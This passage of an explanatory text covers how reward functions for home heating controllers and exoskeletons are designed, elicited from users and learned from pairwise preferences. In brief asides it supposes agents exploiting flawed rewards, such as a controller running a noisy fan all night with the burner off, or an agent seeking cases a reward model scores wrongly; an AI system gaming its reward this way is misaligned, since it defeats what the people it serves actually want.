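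The 68% figure depends on a broad definition of overfitting. A final reward counted as overfitted if one of the participant's other attempts beat it by an average of just 4 fed steps per episode with any one of three algorithms. The participant may have been using different settings, under which the final reward was better. These rewards often transferred badly, but the result does not show that trial and error made them worse for their original purpose.

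A separate experiment by Booth and colleagues supports the concern about transfer. They took 107 rewards that participants had written and that worked in easy layouts, then trained four algorithms on each. The correlations between the algorithms' rankings of these rewards ran from −0.08 to 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order. For two of the algorithms, the best reward simply gave 1 when the agent was fed and 0 when it was hungry. The rankings used performance over the whole training period, so a reward could rank low because the agent learned slowly, even if it behaved well in the end.

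In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked whether people without this training would do better by stating a goal instead. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. They then tried to specify each behaviour both by selecting the facts that should be true at the end and by giving points to combinations of facts and actions.

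| | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the main study | 18% | 47% |
| Correct when videos showed which facts became false | 73% | 67% |
| Average workload in the main study, 0 to 20 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Participants who found this method easier | 87% | – |

The main problem with goals was that people included intermediate steps. They selected "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible. A points table can more easily include such steps. The two methods performed about equally when new videos made the changes clearer, but only five people took part in that version. Writing rewards took about 80% longer than stating goals.

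The results are encouraging for letting occupants specify their own rewards, but the tasks were easy. Rani and colleagues gave participants a short list of relevant facts, and nothing in the tasks happened by chance. Participants also knew which behaviour they were supposed to produce, whereas an occupant writing a reward for a winter of heating has to work out what they want as well as how to express it.

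### Keeping what trial and error teaches

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same. Trial and error makes sense because people often discover what they want by seeing what they get. An occupant may not think to mention noise until the furnace wakes the baby. Adding a term for noise then makes the reward a better description of what the household values.

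Knox and colleagues approve of trial and error when observed behaviour changes the designers' idea of a good outcome, provided the designers change the reward only to match the new idea. They also accept it for tuning a separate shaping reward. They object to designers changing the definition of the task because a particular algorithm performs poorly on it.

The loophole check can help tell these situations apart. When a system behaves badly, the designer can calculate the return of what it did and of what it should have done. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward needs to change. If the good behaviour scores higher, the learner has failed to find it, and the designer should try longer training, another algorithm or separate shaping. The learning controller in the Indiana house probably failed in this second way, since it chose a cooler setting than its written reward favoured.

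Knox recommends writing the true reward without shaping, adding any shaping separately, and plotting the true and shaped returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the problem is in the shaping. Testing the true reward with a second algorithm would also show whether the reward's success depends on the first algorithm.

The designer should also keep some test situations out of the tuning process. A participant in Booth and colleagues' study who happened to see only nearby food and water could have confidently submitted a faulty reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for driving environments likely to expose a reward's faults. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. In one of the revealing cases, the self-driving car crashed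 on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

A written reward is most trustworthy in the situations its designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations. For a heating controller, useful additional tests might include a week of frost, a window left open and a weekend when nobody is home.

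## Asking users what an outcome is worth

A test during a week of frost can show that a heating controller lets the house cool to 16 degrees to save $4 a day. Whether that is a mistake depends on the occupant, and the most direct way to find out is to ask. Learning a person's utility by asking questions is called *elicitation*.

The table gives an invented occupant's answers to five kinds of question about a five-hour evening. The best evening available is at 21 degrees and the worst is at 12.

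| Type | Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | If 12 degrees scores 0 and 21 scores 10, what does 18 score? | 6 | A rough score of 0.6 |
| Standard gamble | What chance of 21 degrees, with 12 otherwise, is as good as a certain 18? | 80% | A utility of 0.8 |
| Willingness to pay | What would you pay for 21 degrees tonight instead of 18? | $3 | 20 cents per degree-hour |
| Choice between bundles | 21 degrees and a $6 bill, or 18 degrees and a $4 bill? | 21 degrees | At least 13 cents per degree-hour |
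| Relative value | What saving would make one degree less acceptable for an hour? | 25 cents | 25 cents per degree-hour |

### Ratings and gambles

Ratings are quick and easy to understand, but the gap between 6 and 10 isn't based on any choice the occupant would make. Suppose running an old furnace at full output heats the house to 21 degrees on 70% of evenings and leaves it at 12 on the rest. A controller that treats the rating as a utility will choose this gamble, valued at 0.7, over a certain 18 degrees, valued at 0.6. But in the standard gamble, the same occupant valued the certain evening at 0.8, so the controller would choose wrongly.

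The standard gamble yields the number the controller needs. However, Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, consider it practically impossible to answer with confidence, since few people know whether they would want an 80% chance or a 75% one. They prefer *bound queries*, which ask only for a choice. For example, the occupant could be asked to choose between a certain 18 degrees and a furnace that reaches 21 half the time. Choosing the certain 18 degrees puts its utility above 0.5. If the occupant then turns down a 75% chance of 21 degrees but accepts an 87.5% chance, the utility is between 0.75 and 0.875.

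Each answer halves the range, but the questions get harder as the two options become almost equally good. Simple halving also never revisits an earlier answer, so a single wrong answer excludes the true value from the final range. If each of four answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 34% chance of this happening.

### Prices and bundles

Willingness to pay puts comfort in the same unit as the gas bill. It also works well alongside the standard gamble. The occupant would pay $3 to go from 18 degrees to 21, which is a gain of 0.2 in utility. The drop from 18 to 12 is a loss of 0.8, so it should cost about $12, or twice as much per degree. A flat price of 20 cents per degree-hour would undercharge the controller for a really cold house. (This ignores any effect of the occupant's attitude to risk on the 80% answer.)

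People tend to name higher prices when they don't have to pay them, which economists call *hypothetical bias*. In *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization*, Gajos and Weld (2005) also object that questions about dollar amounts are too abstract. They discuss an earlier system that asked computer users how much they would pay to avoid an interruption, and they expect more accurate answers when people can see the actual options.

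The direction of the question also matters because people usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. This is why the invented occupant asks for 25 cents to lose a degree but offers only 20 to gain one. A price can also cover more than one thing. In the auctions described in *Privacy, Altruism, and Experience* (2019), some people bid to pay for medical uses of their internet search history, and others bid to be paid for them. In the paper's models, the data was worth about twice as much as the health service. An occupant's price for a cooler room may likewise partly reflect a dislike of losing control of the thermostat.

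Designers can use relative-value questions to check a weight they have already chosen. The learning controller in the Indiana house used a price of $3 per degree-hour of discomfort. To check that price, a designer could ask the occupants whether they would let the house be one degree colder for an hour in return for $3. Over eight hours they would earn $24, and they could put on a jumper to stay warm. Most people would probably accept, which suggests that the price was too high.

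Market researchers often use *conjoint analysis*, in which people choose between bundles of attributes and the researcher infers how much of one attribute they would trade for another, instead of asking them for a price. An occupant who picks 21 degrees with a $6 bill over 18 degrees with a $4 bill values the extra warmth at $2 or more. If the same occupant chooses the 18-degree bundle when the bill for 21 degrees is $8, the extra warmth is worth at most $4, or 27 cents per degree-hour. Adding furnace noise to the bundles would let the researcher estimate the value of quiet as well. But when bundles have many attributes, people may simplify the choice by looking only at the bill, and collecting more choices won't reveal the value of an attribute that the researcher left out.

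### Asking people after they have tried it

An occupant who has never spent an evening at 18 degrees has to guess what it would be like. Hui and Boutilier tested whether people answer differently after trying the options. They used a PowerPoint toolbar that suggests font styles to someone highlighting words on a slide. A perfect suggestion saves four manual steps, but the user may have to scan one, five or ten icons to find it. They made some tasks harder by offering only similar-looking fonts and colours. Three levels of help, three toolbar lengths and two levels of difficulty gave 18 possible outcomes.

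Thirteen people answered bound queries from descriptions and screenshots. Another eight did ten highlighting tasks with each option before choosing between them. When an option was an 80% chance of the best toolbar, they used the best toolbar for eight tasks and the worst for the other two, in random order.

One of these eight was indifferent between that gamble and a toolbar of ten icons that included the perfect one, which gives the ten-icon toolbar a utility of 0.8. A program can use this number to decide what to show. Suppose it has a 50% chance of guessing the right style with one icon and a 90% chance of including it among ten. A single correct icon on an easy task is the best outcome and has a utility of 1. If a single wrong icon has a utility of 0.2 (an invented figure), showing one icon has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Showing ten has an expected utility of at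 least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so this user is better off with the longer toolbar.

Across all outcomes, the average utilities in the two groups differed significantly. People who had used the toolbar valued most outcomes more highly, and Hui and Boutilier suggest that those who only imagined it underestimated how much effort it would save over many tasks. But only one of the 18 outcomes differed significantly when tested separately, and at the 5% level we would expect about one to do so by chance. Hui and Boutilier also acknowledge that the study can't establish that answers based on experience are truer.

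Sessions where participants experienced the options also took longer, averaging two hours in total against 30 minutes for the hypothetical questions. Participants tired early in these sessions and needed breaks to avoid confusing the options. People answering hypothetical questions didn't seem tired, but they sometimes contradicted their earlier answers.

Hui and Boutilier then tried two shorter procedures. Nine people trained with the toolbar and then answered hypothetical questions, which took 30 minutes in all. Their utilities were generally lower than those of people with no training, perhaps because they had trained long enough to notice the nuisance of scanning icons but not the effort saved. Eight others had the training and also answered five questions after hands-on tasks, which took an hour. Their answers came closer to those of the group with full experience.

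A heating app could have the same problem if it asked an occupant about an 18-degree living room after one chilly evening. The occupant would have felt the discomfort but not yet seen a smaller bill.

### Learning a formula from corrections and choices

Measuring outcomes one at a time is impractical when there are thousands of them. Gajos and Weld built a tool called ARNAULD that learns the weights in a formula instead. They tested it with SUPPLE, a program that designs on-screen controls for devices like stereos and classroom lights. SUPPLE picks the layout with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of more than 40 factors, such as whether the user sets a number with a slider or a drop-down list. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising a reward with the opposite sign.

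ARNAULD collects preferences in two ways. Users can correct a layout by right-clicking a control and choosing a replacement, or they can answer questions about which of two layouts is better. If a user prefers a slider for the lights, ARNAULD adds the condition

cost of the drop-down list ≥ cost of the slider

where each cost is the sum of the weights that apply to that control. It then searches for weights that satisfy the conditions by as wide a margin as possible. Because people make mistakes and contradict themselves, it can violate some conditions in return for a penalty.

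Someone who prefers a slider when judging it in isolation may dislike its effect on the rest of the screen, because sliders can take up so much room that other controls have to move to separate tabs. When a choice has side effects like this, ARNAULD also asks the user to compare the two complete screens. A heating app would likewise need to ask occupants to compare temperature and cost together, since someone who wants a warmer bedroom may change their mind on seeing the bill.

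Gajos and Weld observed two SUPPLE developers and two experienced programmers using the tool. All four found good weights in 10 to 15 minutes. The developers had already spent 20 to 40 minutes setting the weights by hand, so practice may account for some of the time saved.

The developers' answers contradicted their own hand-set weights in 26% and 22% of comparisons. Either the weights never matched the developers' preferences, or seeing real layouts changed those preferences. Both are reasons to show people concrete outcomes before trusting a formula, even one those people wrote.

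In simulations, Gajos and Weld found that about 25 answers, a manageable number for a real person, were enough to produce nearly ideal layouts, even when 10% of the answers were wrong. But the simulated users' preferences followed a weighted sum of the same factors that ARNAULD used, and a real user may care about other factors.

### An auction for walking uphill

People who answer a survey usually lose nothing by exaggerating. In *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance*, Medrano, Thomas and colleagues (2023) gave 16 people a financial reason to be honest about how much they valued wearing a powered ankle exoskeleton. Participants put a price on the whole experience, including the device's weight and discomfort. The researchers' earlier experiment had found that most wearers don't notice the energy that such a device typically saves.

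Participants stood on a steep treadmill and, every two minutes, bid the payment they wanted for walking the next two. The lowest bidder walked and received the second-lowest bid, a format economists call a Vickrey auction. A participant who lost rested until the next round.

An honest bid in this auction does at least as well as any other, whatever the rivals do. Suppose a participant would accept no less than 80 cents to walk for two minutes. If the lowest rival bid is 90 cents, a bid of 80 cents wins and earns 90, for a gain of 10 cents, while a bid of $1 loses and gains nothing. If the lowest rival bid is $1.20, both bids win and earn $1.20, so asking for more makes no difference. A bid of 60 cents could win when the lowest rival bid is 70 cents, and the participant would then earn too little to make up for the walk.

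Participants bid in separate sessions with no exoskeleton and with a powered one, and some also bid while wearing an unpowered one. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's bids, which rose with fatigue, and compared the total price of walking in each condition.

| | Value relative to the price of walking without the device | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing the device with the power off | −31.8% | −$18.60 |
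| The assistance alone | +33.8% | +$19.80 |
| Wearing the device with assistance | +5.8% | +$3.40 |

The assistance was valuable, but the burden of wearing the device cancelled most of the benefit. The net gain of $3.40 was not significantly different from zero. (The first two rows don't add up to the third because they include only ten people.) The average also hides large differences between people. Nine of the 16 gained more than day-to-day variation would explain, and four lost more than it would explain.

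The percentages are safer to rely on than the dollar amounts. Medrano and colleagues converted the percentages to dollars using a baseline of $58.50 an hour from the fitted curves, but the average bid across all conditions was 75 cents for two minutes, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, the assistance would be worth only about $7.60 an hour.

The auction has other limits as a measure of value. It measures how much people want to be paid for effort, and they might offer much less to rent the device. Participants bid against computer programs, although the researchers told them their rivals were people. Participants also learned the winning price after each round, which could have influenced their next bid.

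An energy company could run a similar auction for heat, in which households bid the payment they want for letting their homes cool by two degrees for an hour. As with discomfort priced by wages, poorer households would lose out, because they would probably accept lower payments and spend more hours in the cold. *Comparative Analysis of Economic Instruments in Intersection Operation* (2020) models an auction in which cars bid for the right of way at a junction. Drivers who value their time at or below the median of $30 an hour would prefer the ordinary rules, and these drivers are probably poorer on average.

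Medrano and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each person's bids with their own baseline. A heating controller could do something similar in a shared house by asking each resident to weigh an hour of cold against something other than money, such as a noisy furnace at night.

### Asking in ordinary language

In all of these methods, somebody has to list the relevant attributes in advance. Users who can answer in their own words may mention something that nobody listed.

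Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a dialogue system that turns a user's explanations of their values into a reward model. In one study, 21 people used it to explain what counts as respectful behaviour by an agent that picks apples among its neighbours' orchards. The system shows a few very different examples of the agent's behaviour, and the user explains whether each is respectful. A language model then tries to infer the user's criteria and suggests others to consider, such as whether the agent picks up litter. After replying, the user judges the example that the system classifies with the least confidence. The same language model, prompted with the whole conversation, then serves as the reward model, giving 1 for respectful behaviour and 0 otherwise.

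Participants used 12 different criteria between them, and only one pair of people used the same set. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven criteria each. Some criteria depended on what had happened earlier, such as whether a neighbour had trespassed first, so a reward based only on the current positions would not have captured them.

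A second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option could harm someone. The table shows how well each method predicted people's judgements of new examples. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Respectful behaviour | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with suggested criteria | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without that discussion | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
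| One small network for everybody | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue did best where people disagreed most about the right answer. It needed only four examples from each person in the first study and six in the second, but talking about an example takes much longer than labelling it. The conversations averaged 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second, while 30 labels would have taken about 8 and 7 minutes at the speed participants worked. For the car dilemmas, labelling examples was faster and more accurate, at least when the network received the facts of each dilemma as numbers.

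The dialogue may also have changed the preferences it was meant to measure. Participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, and several reported that the system's suggestions had made them revise their idea of respect. If the language model mentions litter and the user starts to take it into account, that user's later labels become easier for the model to predict. Blair and colleagues see these changes as people working out their values through reflection. They may be right, but the test can't show whether people did that or adopted the system's ideas.

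The studies also did not show how an agent would behave with these rewards. In an earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), the researchers say that they trained no agents on the rewards, but expect an agent to be about as accurate as its reward model, as earlier research had found. That seems optimistic for a model that is wrong about a third of the time, because an agent may learn to seek out the cases where the model rewards it by mistake. The language models they used are several generations old, and newer ones might make fewer mistakes.

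Consulting a language model throughout training also takes a lot of computation, so designers sometimes have it write the reward function in advance. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) reports a study in which people watched videos of agents trained on such rewards and judged whether the agents followed a written description. In some cases, only two of eight candidate rewards of the ordinary, single-level kind produced an agent that could finish a kitchen task. A user's clear description may still lead to a reward that doesn't work, so someone has to test the reward by training an agent on it.

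Language models can also fill in part of a reward while the user supplies the rest. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this for a robot arm that carries objects such as a cup of coffee. The user first demonstrates the task, and the system works out which features it learned poorly from the demonstrations, perhaps the distance to a person. A language model judges which features are irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple on the table. The robot then offers two movements that differ in the poorly learned feature and tells the user to focus on that feature when choosing.

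In simulations, starting from this diagnosis beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both this starting point and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. This is a promising way to reduce fatigue, because users can answer without keeping every aspect of the task in mind.

The method depends on the language model correctly identifying which features matter, though. Merker and colleagues treat each answer as if it reflected only the features that the robot asked about. A feature that the language model labels irrelevant starts with a weight near zero, and these answers can't raise it. If the model labeled furnace noise irrelevant, an occupant could answer every question correctly and still end up with a noisy furnace. A heating app could guard against this by first asking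 the occupant in ordinary language what bothers them at home, then having them choose between descriptions of specific evenings to estimate how much each complaint matters to them.

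## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

An occupant who can't give a numerical rating to an evening at 18 degrees can usually say whether it was better or worse than the previous evening. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* builds a reward function from comparisons like this. The user experiences or watches two examples of behaviour and picks the better one, and a program searches for a reward function that gives the chosen behaviour the higher score.

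Comparing is easier than scoring because it needs no fixed scale. An occupant who rates an October evening 6 and a December evening 7 may have enjoyed the December evening more, or may have become a more generous rater. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used comparisons in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* because walking in a motorised exoskeleton is so unfamiliar that wearers struggle to score it reliably. Wearers also had difficulty remembering more than two walks at once, so the researchers asked them to compare each walk only with the one before.

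However, a choice between two options carries little information. Even with perfect answers to perfectly chosen questions, it takes four choices to single out one of 15 step lengths, and 20 to single out one of the million combinations of six settings with ten levels each. Users also make mistakes, so a program needs a model of how often they do.

### Turning choices into numbers

The usual theory is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If option A has utility u(A) and option B has utility u(B), the probability that the user chooses A is

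P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

When the utilities are equal, the user picks at random. The user chooses the better option 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3, so mistakes are more likely when the utilities are close.

The program infers utilities from choices. Suppose an occupant chooses 21 degrees over 18 on 73 occasions out of 100, and 18 over 15 on 88 out of 100. The utility differences are then 1 and 2, so the difference between 21 and 15 should be 3, and the occupant should choose 21 over 15 95% of the time. If the occupant instead chooses 15 over 21 a quarter of the time, the model doesn't describe this person well.

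The model estimates how much better one evening is than another from how inconsistently the occupant chooses between them. An occupant who always chose 21 over 18 and 18 over 15 would reveal only the order of the three evenings, which isn't enough to decide between gambles. The best-fitting differences would also grow without limit, because a larger difference always makes perfectly consistent choices more likely. Programs prevent this by treating very large differences as improbable from the start.

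For behaviour that unfolds over time, the program usually takes u to be the sum of the predicted rewards in each clip. It then adjusts the reward function to minimise the total of −ln P over all the choices the user made. A choice adds 0.13 to the total if u is 2 higher for the chosen clip than for the rejected one, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower, so confident wrong predictions have the most influence on the adjustment.

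### The learning loop

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure as a cycle. For a heating controller, it would go like this:

1. The controller runs the house with some starting policy, and the program records what happens.
2. The program selects pairs of recorded evenings for the occupant to compare, ideally pairs whose answers would teach it the most.
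3. The occupant picks the better evening in each pair.
4. The program fits a reward model to all the choices so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy using the model's rewards. The new policy produces new evenings, and the program returns to step 2.

The occupant judges only a few evenings, and the reward model scores the thousands that the learning algorithm needs. The cycle needs repeating because a better policy produces evenings unlike those the occupant has judged. In the first round, the model's training data may not include a house that is warm at seven and cool by nine, so its score for such an evening is likely to be unreliable.

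### Strong preferences and careful answers

The Bradley-Terry formula above assumes a fixed amount of noise. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, include a noise level c:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)) / c))

An occupant with a mild preference who answers carefully might have a utility difference of 1 and a c of 1. One with a strong preference who answers carelessly might have a difference of 2 and a c of 2. Both choose the better evening 73% of the time, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), another paper led by Knox, notes that scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the noise, and therefore omits the noise level.

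This is harmless when the program only has to find one person's best policy, because scaling the reward doesn't change which policy is best. It matters if the designer then subtracts the gas bill, in dollars, from the learned comfort reward. The careless occupant's comfort would count for half as much as it should, and the house would be too cold.

One solution is to include the bill in the options. If the program fits a × comfort − b × dollars, it might estimate a = 2 and b = 1 for someone who answers carefully, and a = 1 and b = 0.5 for someone with the same values who answers carelessly. Both would pay $2 for a unit of comfort, because the noise shrinks both weights by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

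Comparisons also don't show whether the better option is any good. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), nine adults using ankle or elbow exoskeletons compared settings and also rated each one as acceptable, unacceptable or somewhere in between. When someone chose the setting they had rated lower, they repeated the rating and the comparison until the two agreed. This catches mistakes, but it removes some of the inconsistency that would help the model estimate how similarly the person values two settings.

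### Trials with exoskeletons

Exoskeletons suit this method because a wearer can feel a new setting within seconds and no instrument measures comfort. In most of these trials, the program learns the value of a whole setting, such as a step length, so it can recommend the setting with the highest learned value without training a policy.

Both trials by Tucker and colleagues used Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that walks for its wearer. Wearers didn't need to make an effort, so their energy use didn't show which walk they preferred. In the first trial, the program searched 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each walk, the wearer said whether it was better than the last and could ask for a longer or shorter step.

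The program kept track of which utility functions were plausible given the answers so far. Before each walk, it drew one of these functions at random and tried the step length that scored highest on it, so it repeated promising lengths while still exploring uncertain ones. It also assumed that similar lengths feel similar, so each answer gave information about neighbouring lengths.

The later trial tuned six settings, including step width and how far the pelvis tilts. Considering every combination at once would have taken too much computing, so the program searched along one random line at a time, each passing through the best gait found so far.

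Three other teams worked with devices that assist the wearer's own walking:

- Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, began with a neural network trained on other people's preferences. It suggested new settings for wearers to compare with their previous choice.
- Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, fitted a weighted sum of six features of the assistance, such as its strength and timing. Wearers tried each setting for 20 seconds.
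- Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, also tuned six features of hip assistance, but without assuming a weighted sum or using anyone else's data.

| Trial | Settings tuned | Wearers | Comparisons per search | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, 2019 | 1 | 3 | Up to 19 | All three wearers ranked three step lengths as the model did |
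| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | 6 | 6 | Up to 29 | Learned gait beat random gaits in 20 of 24 choices |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 | 13 | 43 on average before settling | Learned setting beat random ones 88% of the time |
| Ramella and colleagues | 6 | 8 | 12 | Four wearers failed to confirm their choice when rise times changed |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 20 | Learned setting beat random ones 90.7% of the time |

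(The 13 wearers come from the ankle study's dataset. The University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023) gives 14.)

The comparison counts aren't fully equivalent. In Tucker and colleagues' 2020 trial, wearers could also suggest a change after each of the 30 walks, and the program treated the suggested gait as better than the one they had just tried. These suggestions provided up to 30 more comparisons, but the wearer had to imagine the suggested gait.

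The 20 wins out of 24 are good evidence that the method learned something, since random choices would produce at least that many wins less than once in a thousand attempts. The learned gait won all four validation choices for four wearers, three of four for another and only one of four for the last. But four choices are too few to show much about any one wearer, because random choices would produce a perfect score one time in 16.

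The program's chosen setting could win nearly 90% of comparisons against random settings without being the best one. If a wearer never made mistakes, any setting better than 88% of the alternatives would win 88% of the time. A default setting chosen by an engineer is harder to beat than a random one. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes a prosthesis user whose preferences guided a search over four settings. The user later ranked three controllers and put the one the search had started from first. This result comes from one person, but it suggests that trials should include the starting setting in the final test.

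Liu and colleagues found that wearers rejected the learned setting more often when the random alternative was similar to it. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, and these mistakes do the wearer little harm.

The failures in Ramella and colleagues' trial involved rise time, how quickly the assistance builds to its peak. The researchers suggest that wearers care less about rise time once the peak's strength and timing are right. If so, the program weighted a feature that half the wearers hardly noticed.

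A weighted sum also can't represent a preference for a value in the middle of a range. If it ranks 6 units of torque above 5, it must also rank 8 above 7. For room temperature, it would rank 30 degrees above 21 for anyone who preferred 21 to 18. Ramella and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a weighted sum is a limitation.

People can also tune a device quickly by adjusting it themselves instead of comparing options. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people used a remote control to adjust four timing parameters of a hip exoskeleton. They settled on a favourite in about 11 minutes, after trying a median of 30.5 settings. But in 97.5% of cases they changed only one parameter at a time, which could miss values that work well only in combination. For a thermostat with one dial, letting the occupant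 turn it is probably better than asking for 20 comparisons.

### What people judge in a clip

When a clip shows only part of a task, it isn't obvious what a person is comparing. The common assumption is *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes *regret* instead, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. In a task without chance events and without discounting, it is

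regret = best return available at the start − (reward in the clip + best return still available at the end)

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* gives an example in which two clips both have a partial return of −2, but the left one has a regret of 4. This would happen if each step had a reward of −1 and the agent took two steps away from its goal in the left clip and two steps towards it in the right. The agent would end up four steps further from the goal in the left clip than in the right. A preference model based on partial return predicts that people choose between the clips at random, while one based on regret predicts that they choose the right clip 98% of the time.

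The difference also affects heating. Suppose running the furnace from five to six in the morning costs 2 in gas and leaves the house warm, so that the rest of the morning can be worth at most 5. Leaving it off costs nothing, but the rest of the morning can then be worth at most 1.

| | Furnace on | Furnace off |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from five to six | −2 | 0 |
| Best return still available at six | 5 | 1 |
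| Total | 3 | 1 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |

The occupant has a 12% chance of choosing the clip with the furnace on if they judge by partial return, and an 88% chance if they judge by regret.

The 2022 paper collected people's preferences in a task without chance events and found that regret explained them better than partial return did. It also showed theoretically that preferences based on regret can identify the reward in cases where preferences based on partial return can't. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds that the better fit led to learned rewards that matched human preferences more closely.

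Partial return remains popular because it is easier to use. To calculate regret, the program has to work out the best behaviour again each time it adjusts the reward. A newer method avoids this calculation by learning a policy directly from the preferences. The regret model also assumes that the person knows what the best behaviour would have been, and an occupant who doesn't know how fast the furnace heats the house may not know this.

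Assuming the wrong model distorts the learned reward but can leave the best policy unchanged. If the occupant judges by regret and the program assumes partial return, the program will conclude that running the furnace at five is worth 2 more than leaving it off, when the true reward for that hour is 2 less. But the function it learns equals the true reward plus the change in the best return still available. This is potential-based shaping, with the best available return as each state's potential, so the best policy stays the same. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* also finds the mistake fairly harmless once the designer has dealt with the arbitrary constant in the learned function.

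The learned function could still cause a problem later because it reflects what the old furnace could do. If the occupant installs a faster one that needs to start only at six, the function will still favour starting at five. A reward based only on warmth and gas use would favour the later start.

The dispute matters much less for exoskeletons. When both walks start and end in the same situation, the two models predict the same choice.

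The 2025 paper instead tries to make people's answers fit the model that the program assumes. It reports that showing people the model's quantities, training them to use the model and changing the wording of the question all had significant effects. Showing the quantities requires knowing the true reward, which a home controller still has to learn. Training and wording are more practical, because an occupant could learn to judge an hour of heating by how well it prepared the home for the morning without anyone knowing their reward.

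### Mistakes that don't average out

The Bradley-Terry model treats mistakes as random, so more answers should cancel them out. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that this is too simple, because people's feedback is personal, depends on the context and changes as they interact with the system. (A Boltzmann distribution is the general form of the Bradley-Terry choice rule.) The paper proposes research questions and reports no experiment, but the exoskeleton trials illustrate all three points.

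Preferences can differ greatly from person to person. Tucker and colleagues fitted a formula for balance to the choices of five of the six wearers in the 2020 trial and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with each wearer left out in turn. The formula predicted between 62.5% and 100% of the choices for five wearers, but only 12.5% for the other. A measure of steadier walking fitted all of that person's choices. If the choices had been random, the formula would have predicted about 50% of them, so 12.5% shows a consistent preference for something else.

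The answer can also depend on context. An occupant may choose 23 degrees over 20 after coming in from the snow, then choose the reverse after cooking dinner. A model without data on the snow or the cooking will treat these choices as noise and estimate that the occupant has almost no preference. Liu and colleagues handled one kind of context by running a separate search at each of three walking speeds, which tripled the number of comparisons.

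People also change during a trial as they get used to a device or become tired. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, to adapt fully to an exoskeleton. The first-time wearers in Tucker and colleagues' study spent about an hour in an exoskeleton, so they might have preferred a different gait a week later.

Kaufmann and colleagues list other patterns that survey researchers have found, including a tendency to choose whichever option came last. If this tendency adds 0.5 to the utility of the second option, a wearer will choose the second of two equally good settings 62% of the time. If the newer setting always comes second, the program will overrate newer settings, and a thousand more comparisons in that order will reduce the uncertainty in its estimates without removing the bias.

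The designer can fix this by presenting the options in random order. Tucker and colleagues' procedure mostly cancels the effect because each gait is the newer one in one comparison and the older one in the next. Fatigue and misunderstanding are harder to remove. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that researchers often test learning methods on simulated users, whose answers come from a known reward and are always fast and reliable, so those tests can't reveal these problems.

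### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A learned reward can predict a user's choices accurately and still misunderstand them. Suppose the furnace has a noisy fan, and in every pair of evenings, the warmer one is 3 degrees warmer and has 3 more hours of fan noise. The occupant always chooses the warmer evening. The program fits

reward = w₁ × degrees + w₂ × hours of fan noise

The warmer evening scores 3 points higher with weights of 1 and 0, and also with weights of 0 and 1. The second reward increases only with the noise, but both rewards fit every comparison equally well. Both will also pass a test on any comparisons the designer sets aside. A controller that optimises the second reward can run the fan all night with the burner off.

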